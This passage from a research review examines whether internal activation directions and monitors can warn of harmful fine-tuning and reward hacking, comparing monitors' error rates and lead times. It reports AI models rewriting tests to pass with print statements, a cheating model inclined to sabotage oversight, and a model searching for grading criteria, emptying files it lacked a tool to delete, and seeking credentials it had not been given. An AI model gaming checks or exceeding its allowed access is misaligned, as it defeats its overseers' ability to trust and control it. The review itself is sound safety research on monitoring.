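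Rotation has a more limited use within a single run. If a developer fine-tunes a chat model that already refuses well and wants to preserve its refusals, any rotation clearly larger than the difference between two extractions at the same checkpoint is a reason to test the model. None of these studies set an alarm threshold in advance and tried it on new runs, so the rates of missed and false alarms are unknown. A small rotation is also weak evidence that refusals are intact, as Sushi-Coder shows.

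The prompts used to find the refusal direction limit what such an alarm could catch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts and found that they differ. Removing the direction for safety refusals brought refusals of harmful requests close to zero on some sets, but left about 30 to 50% of refusals in categories unrelated to safety. An alarm on the safety direction could miss the loss of those other refusals.

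Another objection is that re-extracting the direction saves little computation over counting refusals. To re-extract it, a developer must run a set of harmful and harmless requests through every checkpoint. To count refusals, the developer only needs to have the model also write the first dozen or so words of each answer, and the count measures the behaviour itself. Re-extraction would therefore be useful mainly if the direction rotated before those refusals began to disappear.

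## Detecting harmful fine-tuning from movement along trait directions

Besides a direction for refusal, an early warning system needs training that changes a model's values in general to also move its activations along known directions. To test whether it does, researchers need to compare the movement in training runs that make a model broadly harmful with the movement in runs that don't. OpenAI made such a comparison in 2025, and in 2026 Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor based on the idea and measured its error rates.

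### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, give the full account of OpenAI's experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of incorrect advice in one of eight subjects such as law and health, and trained control models on correct versions of the same data. The models trained on incorrect data became broadly misaligned, while the controls did not. To find out what had changed inside the models, the team took four steps:

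1. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and measured how strongly each of a sparse autoencoder's 2.1 million features was active.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly induced misalignment in the original model and suppressed it in the fine-tuned ones, without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
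4. They interpreted those ten by examining the texts that activated them most.

The strongest of the ten was the feature for morally questionable characters, which the team named "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. However, the team had ranked the features using nine of these misaligned models, so the perfect separation partly reflects how they chose the feature. The models trained on subtly incorrect advice are a fairer test because they were not used in the ranking, but they cover the same eight subjects.

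The feature also became more active in two cases where models scored 0% for misalignment on the standard test. In the first, the team mixed correct and incorrect data, and the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% incorrect examples. Misalignment became noticeable at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. The second case was a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks, which was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

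The cheating model is good evidence that a feature chosen for one kind of misalignment can reveal another. The mixture results are harder to interpret. Each came from a separate finished model, so together they show sensitivity to small amounts of bad data but don't show the order of events within one training run. A model trained on 5% bad data may also be harmless in practice, which would make an alarm false.

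A single feature captures only part of the harm from fine-tuning. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature produced illegal recommendations 54% of the time on prompts that test for them, but no factually incorrect answers. Eight models trained on bad advice gave factually incorrect answers 61 to 92% of the time. A model that had become unreliable but had not taken on a toxic persona might therefore barely move along this direction.

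OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) showed that some features become less active during harmful training. The feature that declined most responds to clear, practical explanation and is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering with this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the other features that declined could also realign the models, but suppressing them in the original model did little to misalign it. These features seem to protect against misalignment, but their decline does not seem to be its main cause.

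OpenAI has proposed monitoring desirable features, such as candour, to make sure they stay active during training. The assistant persona is an obvious one to monitor, but a fall in its activation would not necessarily mean the fine-tuning was harmful. Steering against the persona made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", so training a model to write poetry might also lower it.

None of these experiments tested a fixed alarm threshold on new training runs. They show that harmful fine-tuning moves GPT-4o along interpretable directions, but not how often an alarm based on that movement would be wrong.

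### A monitor built from seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues measured those error rates in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their seven directions represent honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They extracted each direction from the model before fine-tuning and kept it fixed.

The 115 prompts that the team ran at each checkpoint cover technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, along with some that pressure the model to agree, and none mentions the traits. For a trait with unit direction dₜ, the score at checkpoint k is

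xₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·dₜ / ‖h̄₀‖

where h̄₀ and h̄ₖ are the average activations over the 115 prompts before training and at checkpoint k. If the harmlessness score is −0.2, for example, the average activation has moved against the harmlessness direction by a fifth of its original length.

A regressor, fitted separately for each model, converts the seven scores into a predicted misalignment rate, and the alarm sounds if the prediction exceeds 6%. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts checkpoints into groups by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the harmlessness score is below −0.1, and predicts the average misalignment rate of the calibration checkpoints in the same group. The forest can therefore learn that a fall in harmlessness matters only in combination with another change, but it can never predict a rate higher than the highest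 one in its calibration data.

The calibration data came from 48 fine-tuning runs, with three random seeds for each model and dataset. The four datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which a few answers comply with harmful requests. The team then tested the monitors on 36 runs with three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences were meant to cause misalignment but did not in these models, so they served as harmless training data.

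The error rates given earlier, 1.8% for misses and 2.0% for false alarms, come from the 468 checkpoints of these 36 runs. The monitors had an AUC of 0.989 on the same checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the team estimated uncertainty by resampling whole runs. The 95% intervals are 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

These figures are less impressive than they look because of what the safe group contains. Of its 251 checkpoints, 156 come from the number-sequence runs, which moved the activations only slightly. The other 95 come from runs that became dangerous, and are probably mostly early checkpoints. The test therefore contains few examples of large but harmless movement, which is the hardest case for such a monitor.

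### Simpler monitors on the same runs

The team also used simpler measurements as inputs to the same kinds of regressor and tested them on the same checkpoints. For each measurement except the "evil" vector, the table shows the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints. For the "evil" vector, the team chose the version using calibration data. The table also includes a linear version of the seven-trait monitor.

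| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Single "evil" vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the LoRA weight update, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main axes of movement in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
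| Total distance the average activation moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 sparse-autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The "evil" vector is the most natural alternative to the seven trait directions. Anthropic presented persona vectors as a way to detect shifts in a model's personality during training, and Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the evil vector from the prompts that Chen and colleagues released. With linear regression, it caught nearly all dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Switching to a random forest cut the false positive rate to 8.4% but raised the false negative rate to 14.7%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the evil scores came from 20 prompts and the seven-trait scores from 115.

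Total distance, which uses no trait, ranked the checkpoints better than the evil vector did. This is not very surprising, because the test contains few harmless runs with large movement.

The choice of regressor matters as much as the choice of directions. With linear regression, the seven traits did no better than the evil vector. Boosted trees, another way of combining decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. Cross-validation on the calibration data favoured the two tree methods, with an AUC of 0.916 for boosted trees and 0.889 for the random forest, compared with 0.714 for linear regression. The two tree methods had almost the same balanced accuracy in cross-validation, so a developer could reasonably have chosen boosted trees and had nearly six times as many false alarms as with the random forest.

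The choice of traits matters too. When the team replaced the seven alignment traits with seven unrelated concepts, such as formality, humour and verbosity, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions it missed 43.9%. It still caught more than half, presumably because harmful training moved the activations so far that almost any set of directions picked up some of the movement. The miss rate was much lower with the alignment traits, which is evidence that they carry additional information about harm.

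### One dominant axis

Across the 48 calibration runs, a single axis in the space of the seven scores accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the runs' final positions. Along this axis, mainly harmlessness and helpfulness fall while power-seeking rises, which looks like a general worsening of character.

Because the trait directions overlap, some of this pattern is an artefact of the measurement. The team replaced each run's shift in activations with a random one of the same length and projected it onto the same seven directions. In 95% of these trials, the main axis accounted for at most 54.5% of the variance. The observed figure is well above this, so the runs do share a direction of movement, but a figure of 50% would have been little evidence of one.

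Position along the axis is also a poor way to detect dangerous checkpoints by itself, missing 18.9% of them in the main test. Two Llama runs ended at almost the same point on the axis, but the misalignment rate was 4.0% for the one trained on insecure code and 29.2% for the one trained on subtly wrong advice. Position on a single axis doesn't capture the differences in their individual trait scores, which the random forest can use.

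### Harmless training that moves a model a long way

To supply the missing hard cases, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of first-person stories that endorse recklessness in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a matching story with a safety-conscious narrator for each prompt. They fine-tuned each of the four models on either 1,000 reckless stories or the careful stories for the same prompts, with three seeds each. The table compares the finished models and includes predictions from monitors developed without this dataset.

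| Model | Observed misalignment, reckless / careful | Predicted misalignment, reckless / careful |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% / 0.0% | 14.7% / 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% / 0.0% | 16.3% / 3.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% / 0.0% | 16.3% / 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% / 0.5% | 6.4% / 2.5% |

Careful training moved Llama 72% as far as reckless training did, and Qwen 65% as far. Llama's harmless runs moved further, relative to its original activations, than the harmful runs of any other model, so a fixed limit on distance would not separate harmful runs from harmless ones. The random forest did better because the seven scores changed in different proportions. For Llama, it predicted about a fifth as much misalignment after careful training as after reckless training.

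Across the 312 checkpoints in this experiment, the monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The six dangerous checkpoints they missed had misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, close enough to the 6% cut-off that their labels are uncertain.

Two of the linear monitors had nearly perfect AUCs in this experiment, but their alarms did not separate dangerous checkpoints from safe ones. The Mistral version ranked every dangerous checkpoint above every safe one (AUC 1.000), but its predictions were so high that it raised an alarm on all 45 safe checkpoints. The Qwen version had an AUC of 0.993 and missed all eight dangerous checkpoints because its predictions were too low.

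The prompts were identical, so the subject of the training data cannot explain the difference between the two conditions. But the stories differ in tone and outlook as well as in the behaviour they endorse. A useful further control would be to train on plainly labelled fiction about reckless characters, which might move the same scores without making the model's advice dangerous.

Long training runs also cause harmless movement. The team fine-tuned the models for 626 steps on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Misalignment stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm based only on position along the dominant axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

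To correct this, the team added a long harmless run to the calibration data and built a different alarm. Its inputs were the position on the dominant axis, the step number, and the position divided by the step number. It detected every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. On Alpaca, it raised false alarms only in Gemma, where it flagged 2.8% of checkpoints.

This version depends heavily on its threshold, a predicted probability of 50%. At 40%, it would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous ones. An alarm that uses the step number also learns how far a model normally moves in a given number of steps, so changing the learning rate would probably make it less accurate. Combining the step number with all seven trait scores worked poorly, as the same type of classifier then flagged 95% of Llama's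 harmless checkpoints.

### When the calibration no longer applies

A developer would want to calibrate a monitor once and then reuse it. How well this works depends on what has changed since.

Both harmful datasets in the main test consist of bad advice, as does the medical dataset used for calibration. When the team left medical advice out of the calibration and used it as the test data instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

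In a later analysis, they removed all three bad-advice datasets from calibration but added the reckless sports stories and the number sequences. The monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the bad-advice runs. When they also removed the sports stories, the monitors missed 68.0%.

Much of this failure occurs because a random forest averages the misalignment rates in its calibration data, so it cannot predict a rate higher than any of them. Without the sports stories, the calibration data for Qwen and Gemma contained no checkpoint with a rate above 6%, so their monitors could not predict one, whatever the trait scores were. Llama had only three checkpoints above 6%, and its monitor also missed everything. Mistral had 65, from other kinds of harmful data, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. The monitor can therefore generalise from one kind of harm to another, but only if the calibration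 data includes enough models that have become dangerous.

The team took monitors calibrated on the four smaller models and tested them on two models with 14 billion parameters. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the random forest caught every dangerous checkpoint and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, although the calibration had included a smaller Qwen model. Refitting it on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the share missed to 16.4%, with no false alarms. A developer could not have known in advance which of the two models the original monitor would work on.

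The monitor calibrated on LoRA runs made predictions that were systematically too low under full fine-tuning. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced its misses from 21.7% to 8.9%, but the team used the test labels to find that threshold. Full fine-tuning produced final displacements that closely resembled those from LoRA, with cosines of at least 0.91 on the harmful datasets. Movement along the dominant axis levelled off sooner, within ten steps instead of about 60.

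The most serious failure involved models that were already misaligned when monitoring began. The monitor raised no alarm on any checkpoint, even with the threshold lowered to 5%, probably because it measures displacement from the start of the run and so misses a model that starts misaligned and stays that way.

Recalibrating the monitor on misaligned starting points did not solve the problem. With the cut-off for a dangerous checkpoint set at 5% or 10% misalignment, the new monitor flagged everything. Errors were moderate only at a cut-off of 22%, with 21% misses and 10% false alarms. Using such a monitor therefore requires independent evidence that the starting model is sound.

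### What a calibrated monitor shows about its directions

A monitor can work well even if its directions don't measure the traits they are named after. The regressor only needs scores that change predictably as misalignment grows. If harmful training reliably shifted the activations along a direction labelled "honesty" for reasons unrelated to honesty, the regressor would still learn to use that shift.

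Several results suggest that the trait labels explain little of the monitor's success. Nghiem and colleagues started with all seven traits and removed them one at a time, using only calibration data to decide which to drop. Honesty was the last trait left, and a monitor using it alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test. A monitor using honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as one using all seven traits. But a monitor using harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, the three traits that dominate the main axis, missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one in Llama.

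The most important traits also differ between models. Honesty ranked first of the seven in Mistral but near the bottom in Llama and Qwen, and the median rank correlation between models was only 0.04. If each direction measured the same trait in every model, and harmful data changed the models in similar ways, one would expect the rankings to agree more. But importance rankings are unstable when inputs overlap, because one trait can often substitute for another in the regressor.

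A better way to test a label is to check whether its score follows the matching behaviour. The team collected suitable data, using 20 further prompts for each of the seven traits and a separate judge. They report how the monitor's predictions compare with the average over all seven traits. The correlation is 0.91, and the two agree on whether a checkpoint is dangerous 96.4% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the monitor depends on peculiarities of the standard misalignment test, but it doesn't establish that the honesty score follows honesty or that the sycophancy score follows flattery. The researchers recommend reading the seven traits as a joint coordinate system, not as separate behavioural probes.

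The second premise therefore holds in a limited form. During short LoRA runs on models that started out well behaved, harmful training moved the activations in a recognisable way that differed from matched harmless training. But the evidence only supports reading the seven scores together, after calibration on models known to be dangerous. A fall of 0.1 in the honesty score alone would not show that a model had become less honest.

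### What developers report doing

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes monitoring internal features while training a commercial model. The company identified sparse-autoencoder features for concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those where the feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. Staff then reviewed the most worrying groups.

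In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. It sometimes corrected training problems found this way, but it never used the feature activations as a direct training signal.

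This procedure flags suspicious transcripts, whereas the monitor of Nghiem and colleagues measures how far a whole checkpoint has moved. A single extreme activation is enough to flag a transcript, so the procedure can catch rare behavior that averaging over 115 neutral prompts would dilute. People must still decide what the activation means, and the procedure does not predict a misalignment rate.

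Anthropic also compared the pretrained and final models on matched text, which is closer to tracking trait directions. Emotion vectors were mostly similar in the two, but persona vectors related to rigour were more active in the final model. Steering an earlier version of the model with such vectors ("cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist") had made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Anthropic says the increase is consistent with post-training having instilled a habit of deliberating before acting, and adds that the effects of post-training are generally complex.

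The same system card reports that strongly amplifying features linked to bad conduct often suppressed that conduct, so a rise in such a feature may not mean the model will behave worse. For instance, when the model was searching for login credentials it had not been given, steering towards a feature for unsafe and risky code strongly suppressed the search, and the model often refused outright. The feature may partly represent recognition that an action is unsafe, so amplifying it could make the model more careful.

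The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, also includes white-box analyses of model internals in its section on the reliability of the alignment assessment.

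## Whether internal change comes before behavioural change

The third premise of an early warning system is that, within a training run, the movement appears before the behaviour changes. Even an accurate monitor gives no early warning if it raises an alarm only after the model has begun to misbehave.

### Four meanings of "prediction"

Researchers use "predict" and "early" for several claims that need different evidence. Suppose a model's misalignment rate crosses 6% at step 60 of a 120-step run.

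- Detection after the event means that a score taken at step 120 identifies the finished model as misaligned.
- A concurrent alarm sounds at step 60.
- An advance warning sounds at, say, step 40, while behaviour is still below the threshold.
- A forecast comes before step 1, from the training data, the starting model or the training settings.

Wang and colleagues describe the rise of OpenAI's toxic persona feature at 5% bad data as detecting undesirable behaviour earlier. Here, "earlier" means at a lower share of bad data, not at an earlier training step. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their approach can identify misalignment issues "before they manifest".

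"Early" can also mean early in a single answer rather than early in training. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Activations often revealed the hacking while the visible text still looked harmless. This signal is useful for stopping an answer, but it appears after training has already changed the model.

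The subtitle of *Lagged Coupling* (2026) states as a finding that internal representations become readable before they become causal. This makes it plausible that internal change comes before behavioural change during training. However, a property that a probe can read early is not necessarily a sign that behaviour will change later. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9 even near the start of pretraining, probably because it could identify the harmful prompts from a few telltale words.

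### The timing of the seven-trait monitor

Nghiem and colleagues measured lead time, the number of steps by which their monitor's warning preceded misaligned behaviour. In each run, they found the first checkpoint at which the measured misalignment rate exceeded 6% and the first at which the monitor's predicted rate exceeded 6%. The measured rate passed this threshold in 24 of the 36 test runs. The predicted rate passed it earlier in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The mean lead time was +0.4 steps and the median was zero, with a range from −10 to +20.

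Because the checkpoints were ten steps apart, these figures determine the individual results. All four late alarms were one checkpoint late. Three of the early alarms were one checkpoint early and the fourth was two checkpoints early, since (3 × 10 + 20 − 4 × 10)/24 = 0.4. These eight alarms also account for all of the monitor's errors in the main test. Its five false alarms were the safe checkpoints it flagged in the four early runs, and its four misses were the first dangerous checkpoints in the four late runs.

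The behavioural test is too imprecise to establish leads this short. If the true misalignment rate were 4% at one checkpoint and 8% at the next, the rate measured from 72 usable answers would be above 6% at the first checkpoint 16% of the time. At the second, it would be 6% or lower 31% of the time. This noise could produce a few early and a few late alarms even if the internal and behavioural changes happened together.

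The alarms came earlier, on average, on risky financial advice than on the other dangerous dataset, subtly wrong professional advice. On financial advice, the mean lead was 10.0 steps for Llama, 3.3 for Qwen, and zero for Mistral and Gemma. With three runs per model, these leads add up to 40 steps, but the total over all 24 runs is only 10, so the alarms on professional advice must have been late by 2.5 steps on average. The researchers conclude that the monitor is mainly useful for screening checkpoints with little compute, and that it does not consistently give advance warning.

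This result partly follows from the monitor's design. Its regressor was trained to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect version would have a lead time of zero. A regressor trained to predict the rate 20 steps later would better test whether the seven scores contain information about future misalignment.

### How a lead can appear where none exists

Suppose a model's true misalignment rate rises by 0.2 percentage points per step, and its projection onto an evil direction rises by 0.01 per step. Both start rising from zero at the first step, so neither leads. The developer sets the internal alarm at 0.05, which the projection reaches at step 5, and counts the behaviour as changed when the rate reaches 6%, at step 30. The recorded lead is 25 steps, entirely because of the choice of thresholds. A behavioural threshold of 1% would also have been reached at step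 5, giving a lead of zero.

In practice, the developer could not apply that lower threshold with a small test. At a true rate of 1%, 72 answers contain no misaligned answer about half the time, and even at 2% they contain none 23% of the time. The developer may therefore record a rate of zero at steps 5 and 10 and conclude that the activations moved first. The projection appears to change earlier because it is measured on fixed prompts, without random sampling of answers.

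Testing behaviour at fewer checkpoints than activations can lengthen the recorded lead further. If the developer reads activations every five steps but tests behaviour only every 50, the behavioural crossing at step 30 goes unnoticed until step 50, and the recorded lead grows from 25 to 45 steps.

Such an alarm could still save computation, but a large enough behavioural test would have warned just as early. Nghiem and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using the same checkpoints and the same 6% threshold for both the prediction and the behaviour. This is one reason to take their near-zero lead seriously.

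### Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a behaviour that is easier to date than general misalignment. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems. Code earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so. Training went through three phases:

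1. From step 0 to about step 10, many attempts rewrote the tests. Most failed, because the new tests included checks that the model's own solution could not pass.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly turned to honest attempts, few of which succeeded.
3. From about step 25, the models went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. Successful hacking soon dominated.

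The pattern appeared in both models with each of five random seeds. It depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them and never reached the third phase, but Llama still reached it. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the third phase began sooner.

To look for an internal counterpart, they computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. In each pair, only one sentence expressed a readiness to take an easy but illegitimate route. The direction barely rotated during training. The average projection onto it rose with the hacking rate, but stayed level in runs where the models could not edit the tests. Projections onto it separated hacking attempts from other attempts with an AUC of 97%, compared with 51 to 57% for verbosity, formality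 and code style directions. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the hacking rate less closely.

This is good evidence that the direction detects hacking, since the direction came from text that had nothing to do with code. But it isn't evidence that the score rises before the hacking rate does. The AUC measures how well the score separates hacks from other attempts the model has already made, and the average score rose alongside the hacking rate. The scores also come from activations on those attempts, so they may partly reflect the rewritten tests in the text.

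The first phase makes it harder to define what would count as an internal change coming before the behavioural one, because the models tried to hack from the first step and began to succeed at step 25. An advance warning would have to appear during the honest second phase and distinguish runs that were about to return to hacking from runs that were not, like Phi's on easier problems. A shortcut score that was equally high for failed and successful hacks could not provide such a warning.

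### Changes in the shape of the activations

Another way to look for internal change that comes before behavioural change is to measure when a model's activations change fastest, without choosing a trait to track. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, treated the activations on 250 prompts as a cloud of points and studied its shape. Persistent homology joins every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. As it grows, separate clusters merge, and loops form and later fill in. The distances at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears make up a "barcode", which researchers can compare between checkpoints.

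The team fine-tuned four models on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture, and saved checkpoints every five steps early in training. They measured the speed of internal change by how much the barcode of loops differed between consecutive checkpoints, and the speed of output change by how much next-token probabilities differed. They report when each speed peaked in nine runs, covering three models and three kinds of data. Internal change peaked five steps before output change in five runs and at the same checkpoint in the other four.

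The consistent order is suggestive, but a five-step lead is only one checkpoint interval, so the true lead in those five runs could be anywhere from almost zero to almost ten steps. A peak also marks when change was fastest, not when it began.

The initial burst of internal change did not depend on what the model was learning, which is a larger problem for early warning. In the three models with repeated runs, the team could not distinguish the helpful, harmless and mixed runs during this period (p ≥ 0.92). A developer would have learned that the model was changing, but not whether it was becoming safer. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the average activation, detected the same burst.

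This comparison also measured outputs by next-token probabilities in general, not by a behaviour that reflects values. In the three models that started from pretraining alone, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3%, so there was no change in refusals to compare with the internal change. The refusal rate did rise in the instruction-tuned Phi-3, to between 8 and 40% depending on the data, but the reported lead times do not measure when that rise began.

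### One behaviour as a warning of another

An early sign can also be a behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026), a workshop study, looked for one bad behaviour that appears before another. It shares its main title with the 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. Park, Chauhan and Liu fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and mathematical data with three levels of misalignment, from normal to strong, and saved a checkpoint every two steps. At each checkpoint, a judge model scored the answers for hallucination (invented facts) and malice.

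In the medical runs, hallucination scores rose from step 2 and malice followed. The abstract gives the gap as about 18 to 22 checkpoints, which the presentation describes as enough time to intervene. With one checkpoint every two steps, that is 36 to 44 steps. But the same presentation gives the onset of malice as steps 14 to 16, which makes the gap only 12 to 14 steps, or six to seven checkpoints. The figure of 18 to 22 can't be in steps either, because malice began by step 16.

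The peaks do not explain the figure for the lead either. Hallucination peaked between checkpoints 10 and 30, and malice between checkpoints 15 and 40. These ranges overlap, starting only five checkpoints apart and ending only ten apart. Neither the abstract nor the presentation defines the lead. The evidence therefore supports the order of the two behaviours better than the size of the gap between them. Park and colleagues did not test whether stopping early would help.

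Hallucination would also be an unreliable warning of malice in other subjects. In the mathematical runs, hallucination scores rose above 60 while malice stayed below 0.75. In the medical runs, hallucination may have risen before malice because it is closer to what the model was trained to do. If the training answers contain false medical claims, the model is learning almost directly to invent facts, whereas malice is a broader generalisation that may take longer.

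*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar order when models learned to write insecure code. On average, 93% of that learning happened before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping at the last aligned checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the final coding performance. In the other two, it would have kept 75% and 87%.

A developer may be able to estimate how often a model will show a persona on other subjects from how often it does so on the training subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared these two rates. Under full fine-tuning, they often fell on a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 16% becomes about −1). The slope depended on which layers training updated, so a developer would need to calibrate it for each method.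 Still, it is easy to ask a model a few questions about the training subject, so an internal measurement adds little unless it reveals a problem before the answers would have raised concern.

### Forecasts made before training

Some forecasts made before training use activations. Li and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning has more effect on prompts closer to the training data, and because they measured the distances in the original model, these can be used to forecast the effect. On 822 test prompts, the rank correlation between distance and evil scores averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same prompts before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. In three of the four datasets,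 the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself make a harmful answer more likely.

Zhang and colleagues projected each question's activation onto 150 random directions and fitted a regression on these projections to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning. The regression explained 22 to 52% of the variation between questions, and its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points smaller than that from always predicting the average. Because it is fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, it can predict scores for new questions but can't forecast the outcome of a run before it starts. Li and colleagues' distance measure doesn't require these scores, but it only ranks prompts by risk and doesn't indicate whether the dataset will cause misalignment or at which step.

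Persona vectors could help with the first of these. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. They also found that training on incorrect solutions to mathematics problems makes a model more evil. Such solutions are a useful test for any screening method because their wording need not be malicious. Projection can flag only traits for which the developer already has a vector.

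The most detailed forecast of timing uses no internal signals. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when reward hacking will take over a reinforcement learning run, defined as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. For each training problem, a simulator stores the probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, hack it or do something else. At each simulated step, the simulator draws some attempts at random, then adjusts the probabilities for all the problems. The simulator learns the rules for these adjustments from a few real training runs.

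The random draws affect when hacking takes over because training can reinforce a hack only after the model has tried it. If the probability of hacking a problem is 2%, 16 attempts include at least one hack 28% of the time, and 64 attempts include one 73% of the time. In the real runs, making more attempts per problem could make the takeover happen earlier. The takeover also came at different steps in repeated runs with identical settings, and a model that hacked more at the start did not always reach it sooner.

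The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the takeover in eight unseen training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median takeover step was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual takeover was 0.85. Using five real runs to predict five other runs of the same set-up was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems, which in real training delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

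SimHack needs example runs on the same pool of problems and a program that can recognise the hack, so it forecasts the spread of a known behaviour and could not reveal an unexpected change in values. The threshold of half of all attempts is also high, since hacking is already common well before then. The variation between identical runs still matters for measuring lead time, because the lead in one run may be a poor guide to the lead in the next.

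### What would demonstrate a real lead

In a convincing test, the developer would first fix the direction, the layer and the alarm threshold on calibration runs. They would then set up a second alarm based on behaviour, such as answers to the standard misalignment questions or to questions about the training subject, and choose both thresholds so that each alarm goes off in, say, 5% of harmless runs. This prevents the internal alarm from going off first just because its threshold is lower. The harmless runs should include some that change the activations a lot, and both alarms should use the same closely spaced checkpoints.

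One can also test whether the internal score adds information about the future. Let rₖ be the misalignment rate at checkpoint k and xₖ the internal score. On calibration runs, the developer fits

rₖ₊ⱼ = a + b·rₖ + c·xₖ

which predicts the rate j checkpoints later from the current rate and the current score. If including xₖ improves the predictions on new runs, the score may contain information that current behaviour does not. The current rate must be precise, though, or xₖ may help only by being a less noisy measure of the present. At a true rate of 2%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 72 answers and 0.3 with 2,000.

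Saved checkpoints allow a more direct test. When the internal alarm goes off, the developer can run the 2,000-answer test on that checkpoint to confirm that behaviour has not yet changed. The developer can then continue training several copies of it, each with the data in a different order. If most of these copies later cross the threshold, and copies saved at similar steps in harmless runs do not, the alarm gave advance warning. Training further copies from the same checkpoint on harmless data would show whether the warning came early enough to prevent the change.

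## Whether directions and probes still work on later checkpoints

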